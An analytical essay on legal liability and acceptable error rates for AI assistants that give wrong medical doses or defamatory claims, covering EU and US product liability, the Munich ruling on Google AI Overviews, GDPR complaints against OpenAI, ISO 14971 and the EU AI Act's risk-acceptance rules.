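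In *Krone*, the EU's highest court held that inaccurate health advice did not make a printed newspaper a defective product (Court of Justice of the European Union, *An article in a printed newspaper that provides inaccurate health advice*, press release, 2021). The court treated the advice as a service and the newspaper as only its medium. The error did not concern the newspaper's own characteristics, such as how it was presented or how people should use it. The reader could still bring other claims, such as one for negligence.

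The new directive keeps a similar boundary in its recitals, which exclude information such as the content of media files and e-books. A developer could argue that a wrong dose on a screen is information, just like a wrong time in a newspaper, and that the patient was injured by following the advice, not by a software malfunction.

But the newspaper printed the columnist's words correctly, whereas an assistant composes its own. If it invents a dose, the error comes from how the model produces text, which is a characteristic of the product, and not from a separate author. The recitals also require software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour. If a manufacturer designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, they hold it liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

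The directive still covers some digital information. A service that supplies traffic data to a navigation system can count as a component of that system, so wrong data could make the whole product defective. A dose assistant built into an insulin pump would be easier to bring under the directive than one that only displays text, because the pump acts directly on the assistant's number.

If courts accept this distinction, the source of an error will matter. An assistant that accurately quotes a leaflet with a misprint resembles the newspaper, but one that has the correct leaflet and invents a different dose looks more like defective software. An outdated dose that the model absorbed from thousands of websites falls in between. The patient's injury is the same in all three cases, so this would be an odd basis for deciding who gets compensation. Courts would have a clearer test if they asked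 what safety the public may expect from the product, but *Krone* makes the distinction hard to ignore.

### American law and the safer design

American product liability law is mostly state law. Many courts follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), a summary by legal scholars and practitioners. It treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. The state of the art matters because it limits which safer designs were feasible. Courts in some states also consider what consumers expect, which is closer to the European test.

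If everyone knows that language models confabulate but nobody can build one that doesn't, the development-risk defence fails in the EU because the problem is known. In an American state that requires proof of an alternative design, the patient cannot win just by showing that the model was wrong, but could still point to a feasible change in the rest of the product, such as the database check or a stricter cutoff for abstention. For drug doses, a cutoff that withholds one right answer for every wrong one looks like a reasonable alternative, though the company could more easily attack a cutoff that withholds seven right answers for every wrong one.

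American law is stricter about manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its intended design. A bottler is liable for a cracked bottle even if it took every possible precaution. Courts will more likely treat confabulation as a design problem, because every copy of the software is the same and drawing tokens at random is part of the design. A patient might still compare an occasional wrong dose to a cracked bottle among thousands of sound ones.

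In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a US federal appeals court reached a result similar to *Krone*. Two people had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and the court held that product liability did not cover the ideas in the book. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to produce the intended result might also be a product.

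In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway drew a similar line in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her son's suicide. Conway allowed product liability claims against the company behind Character.AI, a service with chatbot companions, to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas or expressions in it. The parties later settled. A wrong dose could fall on either side, since the sentence stating it is an expression but the lack of a dose check is a design choice. The pastor who is suing OpenAI over his pulmonary embolism may face the same problem with his product liability claim.

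The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would remove some of the doubt. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and it would classify AI systems as products under federal law. It would also make a reasonable alternative design central to many claims, so developers could still argue that nothing safer was feasible.

### The Munich ruling against Google

Product liability would not help a company that loses its reputation, but an injunction might. In January 2026, two related publishing companies in Munich found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, associated them with scams. The summaries appeared when someone searched for the main company's name together with the German word for a scam, which Google's software suggested. One began by confirming that the company was known for dubious business practices. That summary confused the publishers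 with unrelated businesses, and the first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention either publisher.

The publishers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints at that address and referred them to an online form. They used the form, but a search on 10 February still produced a similar summary. On 28 May, the regional court LG München I (2026) granted most of the injunction they had requested.

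Under German law, a person can demand that someone violating their rights stop, even if the violator is not at fault. Google argued that it was merely displaying other people's information and had to act only once it knew of an obvious violation. German courts had long protected ordinary search results in this way, partly because people could hardly use the internet without search engines.

The court declined to extend this protection to AI Overviews. The summaries had their own wording and structure and made claims that did not appear on any of the linked pages, so they were Google's own statements. People can manage without such summaries, and Google can compare them with their sources. The court considered whether Google's duty to check might begin only after a complaint, but did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained twice.

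Google also argued that users can follow the links and that they know not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a false statement does not become lawful just because readers could disprove it. German law already applies this principle to newspaper headlines, since many people never read the article inside. The summaries were complete in themselves and gave no hint that they might be unreliable. The court added that the summaries would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

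This is a sound answer to Google's argument about checking, since the publishers, like Wolf River, would bear the loss if customers did not check. The ruling is less clear about disclaimers. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* notes that AI Overviews now end with a small grey warning about mistakes, but that the judgment does not make clear whether the warning was there in January. The law firm doubts that such an inconspicuous notice would change the result.

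### Why an injunction leaves no room for an error rate

The injunction prohibits Google from repeating particular claims about particular companies, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. If people searched for the publisher and the word "scam" 10,000 times a year, and the false claim appeared in one summary in 1,000, Google would repeat it ten times and face up to €2.5 million in fines. The accuracy of the other 9,990 summaries would not be a defense.

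Accuracy on other subjects is no defence either. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes Google's assurance that the "overwhelming majority" of responses are accurate. It also cites an analysis in which AI Overviews answered 91% of questions correctly, but the publishers would have had the same claim at 99.9%.

Google told the court that the disputed summaries no longer appeared. One new summary warned users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court still saw a risk of repetition because Google had not signed a binding promise with a penalty and could not rule out that its algorithms would repeat the claims. Testing would not have removed this doubt, because by the rule of three, even 3,000 summaries without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 0.1%.

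German courts can fine a company for breaking an injunction only if it was at fault, so Google could try to show that it had done everything reasonable to comply. The court would consider its efforts to suppress the prohibited claims, and a low average error rate would be poor evidence of those efforts.

A limit of zero is much more practical for one claim than for all claims. Google could show no summary for searches about the publisher and scams, which would hardly affect its coverage. Blocking only the exact sentence would be easier but less reliable, because a language model can rephrase the accusation and German injunctions generally also cover statements with the same substance.

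It is harder to prevent the first false claim about each of millions of other companies. TCI Law suggests that Google could avoid nearly all legal risk by never saying anything negative about anyone, but someone who asks whether an email is a scam would then get no useful answer. A duty that begins when someone complains avoids this problem, although the first readers will already have seen the accusation.

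### Other German rulings and the appeals

German courts have not all agreed. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, sees the Munich ruling as part of a trend. He cites a Hamburg court that applied personality rights to a claim a chatbot had made up in September 2025, a higher court in Hamm that based a similar duty on unfair-competition law in May 2026, and a Frankfurt court that accepted such liability in principle. According to PPC Land, the plastic surgeons in the Frankfurt case lost because the summary they complained about was not false when read as a whole.

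*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, reports that a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results on 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich ruling. The court reasoned that users understand such results as summaries of other websites. Grünecker finds this approach more realistic and fears that liability for every summary would lead companies to suppress too much. The rulings do not directly contradict each other, since the Berlin claims rested on different laws. But the Berlin court's view of what users understand is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's, especially when a summary contains claims that none of its sources made.

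The Munich ruling is provisional. Google announced it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), and no appeal decision seems to have followed by early December. Preliminary injunction cases cannot reach Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so the publishers' dispute could get there only through a full lawsuit. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so that case is more likely to produce a nationwide rule.

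### Accuracy as a right under data protection law

The publishers could not rely on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because it protects only individuals. It requires personal data to be accurate, and a company must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data. Individuals can demand that a company correct false data about them. As with an injunction, the company cannot answer such a demand by showing that it is right about nearly everyone else.

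The Austrian privacy group noyb has used these rules against OpenAI. Its first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. In a second complaint, in March 2025, noyb represented Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. The false story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

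The first complaint is technically difficult for OpenAI to resolve because a language model, unlike a database, has no single entry for a birthday that the company can correct. Later versions of ChatGPT could search the web and stopped repeating the story about Holmen, but noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model. Whether that matters depends on whether the model itself counts as containing personal data under the law, or only its answers do.

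A general warning is unlikely to settle such complaints. In May 2024 a task force of European data protection authorities concluded that telling users about possible errors is useful but does not satisfy the accuracy principle. Developers still only have to take "reasonable" steps, and no authority can expect them to check every possible statement about every person in advance. But once someone reports a false birthday, a developer can have the assistant answer "I don't know" when anyone asks for it, which gives the user no date but is not inaccurate.

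## Accepting residual risk in a general-purpose assistant

A developer can correct every false answer that people report, and its assistant will still give others, so somebody has to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. Medical device manufacturers make this decision under ISO 14971, an international standard for risk management, and the EU's AI Act will require a similar one for high-risk AI systems. Both procedures start from the product's stated purpose, and a general-purpose assistant doesn't have one.

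### How a device maker accepts a risk

Van Vroonhoven (2022), in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*, describes the procedure. In outline, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer's top management sets a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, based on regulations, standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of the people affected.
2. The manufacturer writes down the intended use: the illness, the patients, who will operate the device and where, and how it works.
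3. A plan fixes the criteria for acceptable risk before anyone has estimated the risks, which makes it harder to adjust the criteria to fit the results.
4. Engineers list the hazards, reduce the risk from each and compare what remains with the criteria.
5. The manufacturer judges the residual risk from all the hazards together.

For the last step, according to BSI's *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*, the manufacturer can use data on similar devices and the judgement of a team of experts who know how the device works in practice. If the overall risk is too high, the manufacturer has to reduce it further.

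A device can be acceptable even if one of its risks fails the criteria. Medtech Insight's *Benefit-Risk Is Front-And-Center In Latest Revision Of International Risk Management Standard* quotes draft guidance that lets the manufacturer weigh such a risk against the benefits if reducing it further is not practicable. For example, an electrosurgical unit cuts tissue with an electric current. A weaker current would cause fewer burns, but below a certain power the unit no longer works. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) legally requires this weighing. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio", and the benefits considered are mainly those to the patient.

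Accounting for the manufacturer's costs is more awkward. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) recount in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* that the European Commission objected in 2010 when the standard treated "as far as possible" much like ALARP, which takes cost into account. ISO then clarified that the European version excluded economic considerations. Some consultants responded by advising manufacturers to put their economic analysis in a separate document, so companies presumably still weighed costs, but regulators could no longer see how.

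### What Article 9 requires

*Article 9* of the EU AI Act, on risk management, requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks as far as technically feasible. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be "judged to be acceptable". Providers must also test each system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance to suit its intended purpose.

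The article does not specify who decides whether residual risk is acceptable. In practice this will mostly be the provider, because many providers of high-risk systems can assess their own compliance. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed weighing risk measures against a system's potential benefits and involving experts and outside stakeholders where relevant, but the final article includes neither idea.

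Teichmann argues in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the word "judged" implies a reasoned justification. A provider should be able to explain why the remaining risks are minor or why safeguards and benefits outweigh them, much as under ALARP. This reading is sensible because otherwise software that misses 2% of medical emergencies would be hard to defend, even if it replaced nurses who missed 4%. But a stricter regulator could point out that Article 9 never mentions benefits, although the medical device rules do so repeatedly.

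Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. A provider can nearly always add a check, make the system abstain more often or tell users which questions it gets wrong. A provider therefore has a weak argument that the last few confabulations fall outside the article because nobody can prevent them.

### What these procedures take for granted

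An infusion pump has a clear purpose, and the developer of a general-purpose assistant could try to define its product's purpose as clearly by declaring that it is not for medical advice. Where either set of rules applies, this declaration would not exclude health questions, because both cover foreseeable misuse and people predictably ask assistants about their health. But the declaration can help determine whether the rules apply at all. Under ISO 14971, the intended use follows from the manufacturer's specifications and instructions. A developer that promises to answer any question but names no medical purpose can therefore avoid the procedure required for a dose calculator with far fewer users.

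Listing the hazards of a general-purpose assistant is also harder. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how American regulators once limited the risks from debris, toxic release and blast during a rocket launch to 30 in a million each, then replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million, which was about the same in total. Regulators can add up risks only if they know what the main ones are. An assistant's hazards depend on the person asking as well as the question. For example, someone who asks for grapefruit recipes may be taking a statin that grapefruit makes more dangerous.

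The National Academies call such settings "open worlds", where a system encounters new things, such as new diseases, even when used as its designers intended. A safe system has to detect new things and respond appropriately, but novelty detectors also make mistakes. A list of an assistant's hazards will therefore always be incomplete, and someone has to keep adding to it after launch.

Exposure is only partly known. A developer can count how many questions mention a drug, but it usually can't tell whether the patient is a toddler or whether a pharmacist will check the answer. It may know even less about questions that reach its model through another company's product.

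ISO 14971 makes top management responsible for the policy on acceptable risk. But an assistant in a clinic may combine one company's model with another company's software and the clinic's own instructions, and each organization's managers can accept only the risk they know about.

The people who bear the risk have little say in whether it is acceptable. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) noted in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the draft Act defined roles for providers, users and distributors but none for the people an AI system makes decisions about. Article 9 of the final Act requires providers to consider children and other vulnerable groups but gives these groups no part in judging the risk. A patient who asks an assistant about a drug has at least chosen to use the assistant, but the teacher in the earlier example, whom an assistant falsely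 describes as a fraudster, may never have used it.

### How an error rate of 0.5% can hide one of 10%

Suppose a general-purpose assistant answers a million questions and gets 0.5% of them wrong, which is exactly its limit. Only 2% of the questions concern medicines.

| Questions | Number | Error rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| About medicines | 20,000 | 10% | 2,000 |
| About everything else | 980,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
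| All | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 5,000 |

An assistant with an overall error rate of one in 200 could plausibly get one in ten answers about medicines wrong, because machine learning tends to achieve a low overall error rate by doing worse on rare cases to do better on common ones, as the National Academies explain.

The table doesn't even show the worst case. The highest error rate that an overall limit permits on one subject is

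overall limit ÷ the subject's share of questions = 0.005 ÷ 0.02 = 25%

An overall limit would have to be 1 in 50,000 to guarantee at most one wrong answer per 1,000 medicine questions, which is 50 times stricter. By the rule of three, testing the overall limit would take 150,000 error-free answers, while testing the medicine questions separately would take 3,000.

A second assistant might answer only one in 1,000 medicine questions wrongly, but 2% of all other questions. It would give 19,620 wrong answers per million questions, nearly four times as many as the first assistant, but only 20 would concern medicines. If people act on wrong answers about medicines as often as in the dose calculation, and with the same results, the first assistant's wrong answers about medicines would cause serious harm twice per million questions, compared with once per 50 million for the second. A buyer who compared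 only the overall error rates would choose the first assistant, even though it is more dangerous.

### Limits set for each use

Structural engineers set different failure limits for different uses, so an engineer who knows what a building is for can look up its limit. According to figures Zamalloa-Chion collected from an American standard, the target is about one failure in 8,000 years for a storage shed and one in 200,000 for a hospital when the failure would be neither sudden nor widespread. When it would be both, the targets are one in 200,000 and one in 10 million.

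An assistant first has to recognise what a question is for. Suppose that its operator sends medicine questions through a stricter process, such as a database check, which gets one in 1,000 wrong. The program that sorts the questions misses 5% of those about medicines, and the assistant answers these in the ordinary way, with an error rate of 10%. Of 20,000 medicine questions:

- 19,000 go through the stricter process, which gets 19 wrong
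- 1,000 slip past the sorting program, and the assistant gets 100 wrong

The error rate is 119 in 20,000, or about 0.6%, six times the intended limit. To meet that limit, the sorting program could miss at most 1% of medicine questions, even if the stricter process made no errors. The National Academies describe the same difficulty with cars that are allowed to drive themselves only on motorways in good weather, because the software that checks the weather can also be wrong.

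Limits for each use are still much better than one overall limit. An operator can test the sorting program and set it to treat doubtful questions as medical, though the assistant will then abstain needlessly on some of them. The approach works best for a few subjects that are dangerous and easy to recognise. It can't cover every subject, and any limit for "everything else" will again hide some risks.

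### Who may decide what is acceptable

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, which is mainly about military AI, Khlaaf and West (2025) object to AI developers setting their own risk thresholds. They base their argument on the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of risk in nuclear power. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and society should decide which risks are acceptable. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have taken over that decision, and that vague claims about what AI systems are for make it harder to set any threshold.

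In one of Starr's examples, bad advice makes either 365 people ill for a day each or one person ill for a year. The harm formula can count both as 365 lost days, but many people would consider the second much worse. Measuring error rates cannot settle whether they are right, so deciding what risk to accept is not a purely technical matter.

Laux and colleagues make a similar criticism of the AI Act. Deciding that a risk is acceptable is a value judgement, yet the Act leaves it mostly to developers, on the assumption that they have the most expertise. They also object to the idea that a company can establish acceptability once, before it sells a system. They think trust depends on continued controls and accountability. This view suits assistants well because developers update them so often.

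Technical standards do not solve this problem. Fraser and Bello y Villarino warn that the bodies that write them are made up largely of people from the technology industry, have little experience of human rights, and offer few places to anyone else. Industry practice is no more reliable as a guide. In January 2023 Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept from AI, to keep up with OpenAI. Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer an openly reasoned judgement about costs and benefits, along the lines of ALARP, with guidance from a regulator and a say for the people affected.

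These are good arguments against letting developers choose the number alone, but not against having one. Koessler and colleagues, who favour risk thresholds, agree that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set them. They point out that companies already accept some risk whenever they release a model, usually without stating how much. A threshold set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

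Koessler and colleagues note that the law has long dealt with harm that a supplier can neither foresee nor prevent, since causing harm is not always enough to make someone liable. They are responding to a common objection, which they take seriously, that general-purpose AI is like electricity and has too many uses for its supplier to foresee or prevent all the harm. Regulators would have to specify which effects count. For an assistant, they could include a patient taking a wrong dose and exclude the diffuse harm from careless speech.

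Koessler and colleagues worry most that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably, so they want thresholds to inform decisions rather than determine them. They mainly have in mind rare disasters, such as a terrorist building a biological weapon with a model's help. The risk from wrong doses is much easier to estimate because these errors are common enough to count, although it is still uncertain how often users rely on them and how severe the harm is. The case for a binding limit is therefore stronger for ordinary confabulation than for the dangers that most discussions of AI thresholds cover.

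Regulators would still have to choose the number, and their past choices vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from once in a million years to once in 100 billion years, depending on the country and industry. Most regulators seem to have copied their thresholds from elsewhere, and few have compared costs and benefits systematically. Shipping regulators did, but they used companies' revenues as a measure of benefit, which would work badly for assistants that many people use for free.

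### The error rates people accept from AI and from humans

Some researchers have asked people how many errors they would accept. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023), staff at a Copenhagen radiology department answered this question about X-rays of arthritic knees, after the department's new AI system had misclassified its first patient. On average, 44 people accepted an error rate of 11.3% from human readers but 6.8% from AI.

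The AI's error rate in an earlier test was 13%, almost twice what the staff would accept, while humans had made errors in 10% to 14% of cases. The staff's limits would have ruled out the AI and probably some of the humans if applied strictly. The survey was small and informal, and everybody answered about humans first. The researchers also left out one person who accepted error rates of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that answer would raise the average limits to about 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI, so the limit for AI would still be stricter.

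Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were also more forgiving of radiologists who missed a cancer than of AI, because "to err is human". Most expected technology in healthcare to make no mistakes. Two of them reasoned that a radiologist might miss a few cancers in a day, but a systematic error in the AI could affect far more women.

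How strict people are also depends on the task. In *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of German surgeons, about 65% wanted AI for disease screening to perform at least as well as an average specialist with 10 to 15 years' experience. They set a higher standard for AI that supports treatment decisions.

*The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions made by AI* reports different results from patients with this condition, which damages central vision. The patients ranked combinations of features instead of naming an acceptable error rate. Their rankings depended most on the error rate and the presence of a second checker, and little on whether a human or an AI made the decision. Several patients wrote that AI should not be used at all, but the rankings as a whole did not reflect that view. People may hold AI to a stricter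 standard when asked about it in the abstract than when choosing between realistic alternatives.

None of these studies covered language assistants, and an acceptable error rate means little without knowing how harmful the errors are. A misread knee X-ray may delay treatment, but a wrong dose can kill. Regulators can use surveys to learn whether people want a stricter limit for AI than for humans, but surveys are a poor basis for setting the limit itself.

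### Comparing an assistant with what it replaces

An assistant that makes fewer errors than its users' other sources of advice seems easy to accept. Take the earlier rates of wrong doses: one in 2,000 from pharmacists on the telephone, one in 20 from web searches and one in 200 from the assistant. Suppose that 30% of the assistant's users would otherwise have phoned a pharmacist and 70% would have searched the web. Without the assistant, their average error rate would have been

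0.3 × 0.0005 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, or 3.5%

The assistant reduces the rate of wrong doses to 0.5%, a sevenfold improvement. It would reduce errors overall as long as fewer than about 91% of its users would otherwise have phoned a pharmacist. But for the 30% who would have phoned, the risk of a wrong dose is ten times higher. We can't tell from the average whether it is fair to expose them to that risk for the benefit of the others. The operator could reduce the conflict by showing the pharmacists' number beside every dose.

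Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a threshold, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. This difference matters even when the error rates are equal, because every copy of an assistant can make the same mistake on the same day. Comparisons should therefore cover harm as well as the number of errors. Some comparison is still needed, because a patient who can't ask the assistant about a dose has to get that information elsewhere.

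The baseline can also vary. Koessler and colleagues ask whether a new system's risk should be measured against a world without AI or one that already has competitors' systems. If every developer chose the second, each could justify a carelessly built product by pointing to the others' products. Koessler and colleagues also advise stating an increase in risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

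### The EU code for general-purpose models

The EU has a procedure for accepting risks from models without a fixed purpose. It is in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

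Developers who sign the chapter identify the systemic risks from their model and define tiers for each one, based mainly on what the model can do. They then decide whether each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable, and must include a safety margin for uncertainty. If any of these risks is unacceptable, they may not go ahead until they have reduced it. The developer makes this judgement, as under ISO 14971, but must explain its criteria and results to the EU's AI Office.

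Ordinary confabulation mostly falls outside this procedure. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code lists a tendency to hallucinate only as one of many traits that can contribute to a systemic risk.

Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, and a developer could in principle count wrong medical advice to millions of people among them. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and smaller models also confabulate, often more. Tiers based on capability would also suit confabulation badly, because a model gives wrong doses when it knows too little about medicines or fails to abstain, whereas knowing more chemistry makes it more dangerous as a weapons adviser.

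A popular assistant that gives the same wrong dose can therefore fall outside both procedures. It is not high-risk under Article 9 if it has no medical purpose, and the code does not cover such an ordinary error.

### When developer, deployer and user share the risk

The developer of a model largely determines how often it is wrong. The deployer, such as a clinic or a company that builds a product on the model, chooses what to use it for and which checks to add. The user decides whether to act on an answer. A limit on only one of these parties leaves part of the risk uncontrolled.

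*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* reports a simulation based on data about how people rely on AI. With an AI that was right 70% of the time, the predicted rate of wrong final decisions was 14% when people with ten years' experience did simple tasks and 26% when beginners did complex ones. The developer could not have predicted the rate without knowing who would use the system and for what.

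When each party relies on the others, serious harms can increase even if the model's error rate stays the same. In the dose calculation, a database check that caught nine wrong doses in ten kept serious harms to one per million questions. If the deployer leaves out the check because it trusts the developer's test results, serious harms rise to ten per million. If users also act on 10% of wrong doses instead of 1%, because they trust the clinic, serious harms rise to 100 per million.

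In a workable division of responsibility, a regulator would first hear from patients and others at risk, then decide how much harm is tolerable in a few dangerous uses. The deployer would then calculate the error rate its service can tolerate and have a named manager accept the residual risk. For that calculation, the deployer would need the developer to publish error rates by subject for every version of the model, much as a steelmaker states the strength of its steel and leaves bridge design to engineers. A small clinic could not measure these rates itself and would need a warning before an update changed them.

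A developer that offers an assistant directly to the public is also its deployer and should carry both duties. Koessler and colleagues reason similarly about large-scale harm, finding limits on developers especially justified if no company further down the chain can be held accountable. Since a regulator could not write limits for every subject, it could begin with medicines and medical emergencies, where errors do the most harm and other sources of advice exist for comparison.

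Users can reasonably accept some risks for themselves, and Koessler and colleagues list the consent of those affected among the possible grounds for accepting a risk. But consent has to be informed. A patient learns much less from "ChatGPT can make mistakes" than from "one in ten of our answers about medicines is wrong". A parent who accepts that risk also accepts it for the child who takes the medicine, and no user can consent for a teacher whom the assistant falsely calls a fraudster.
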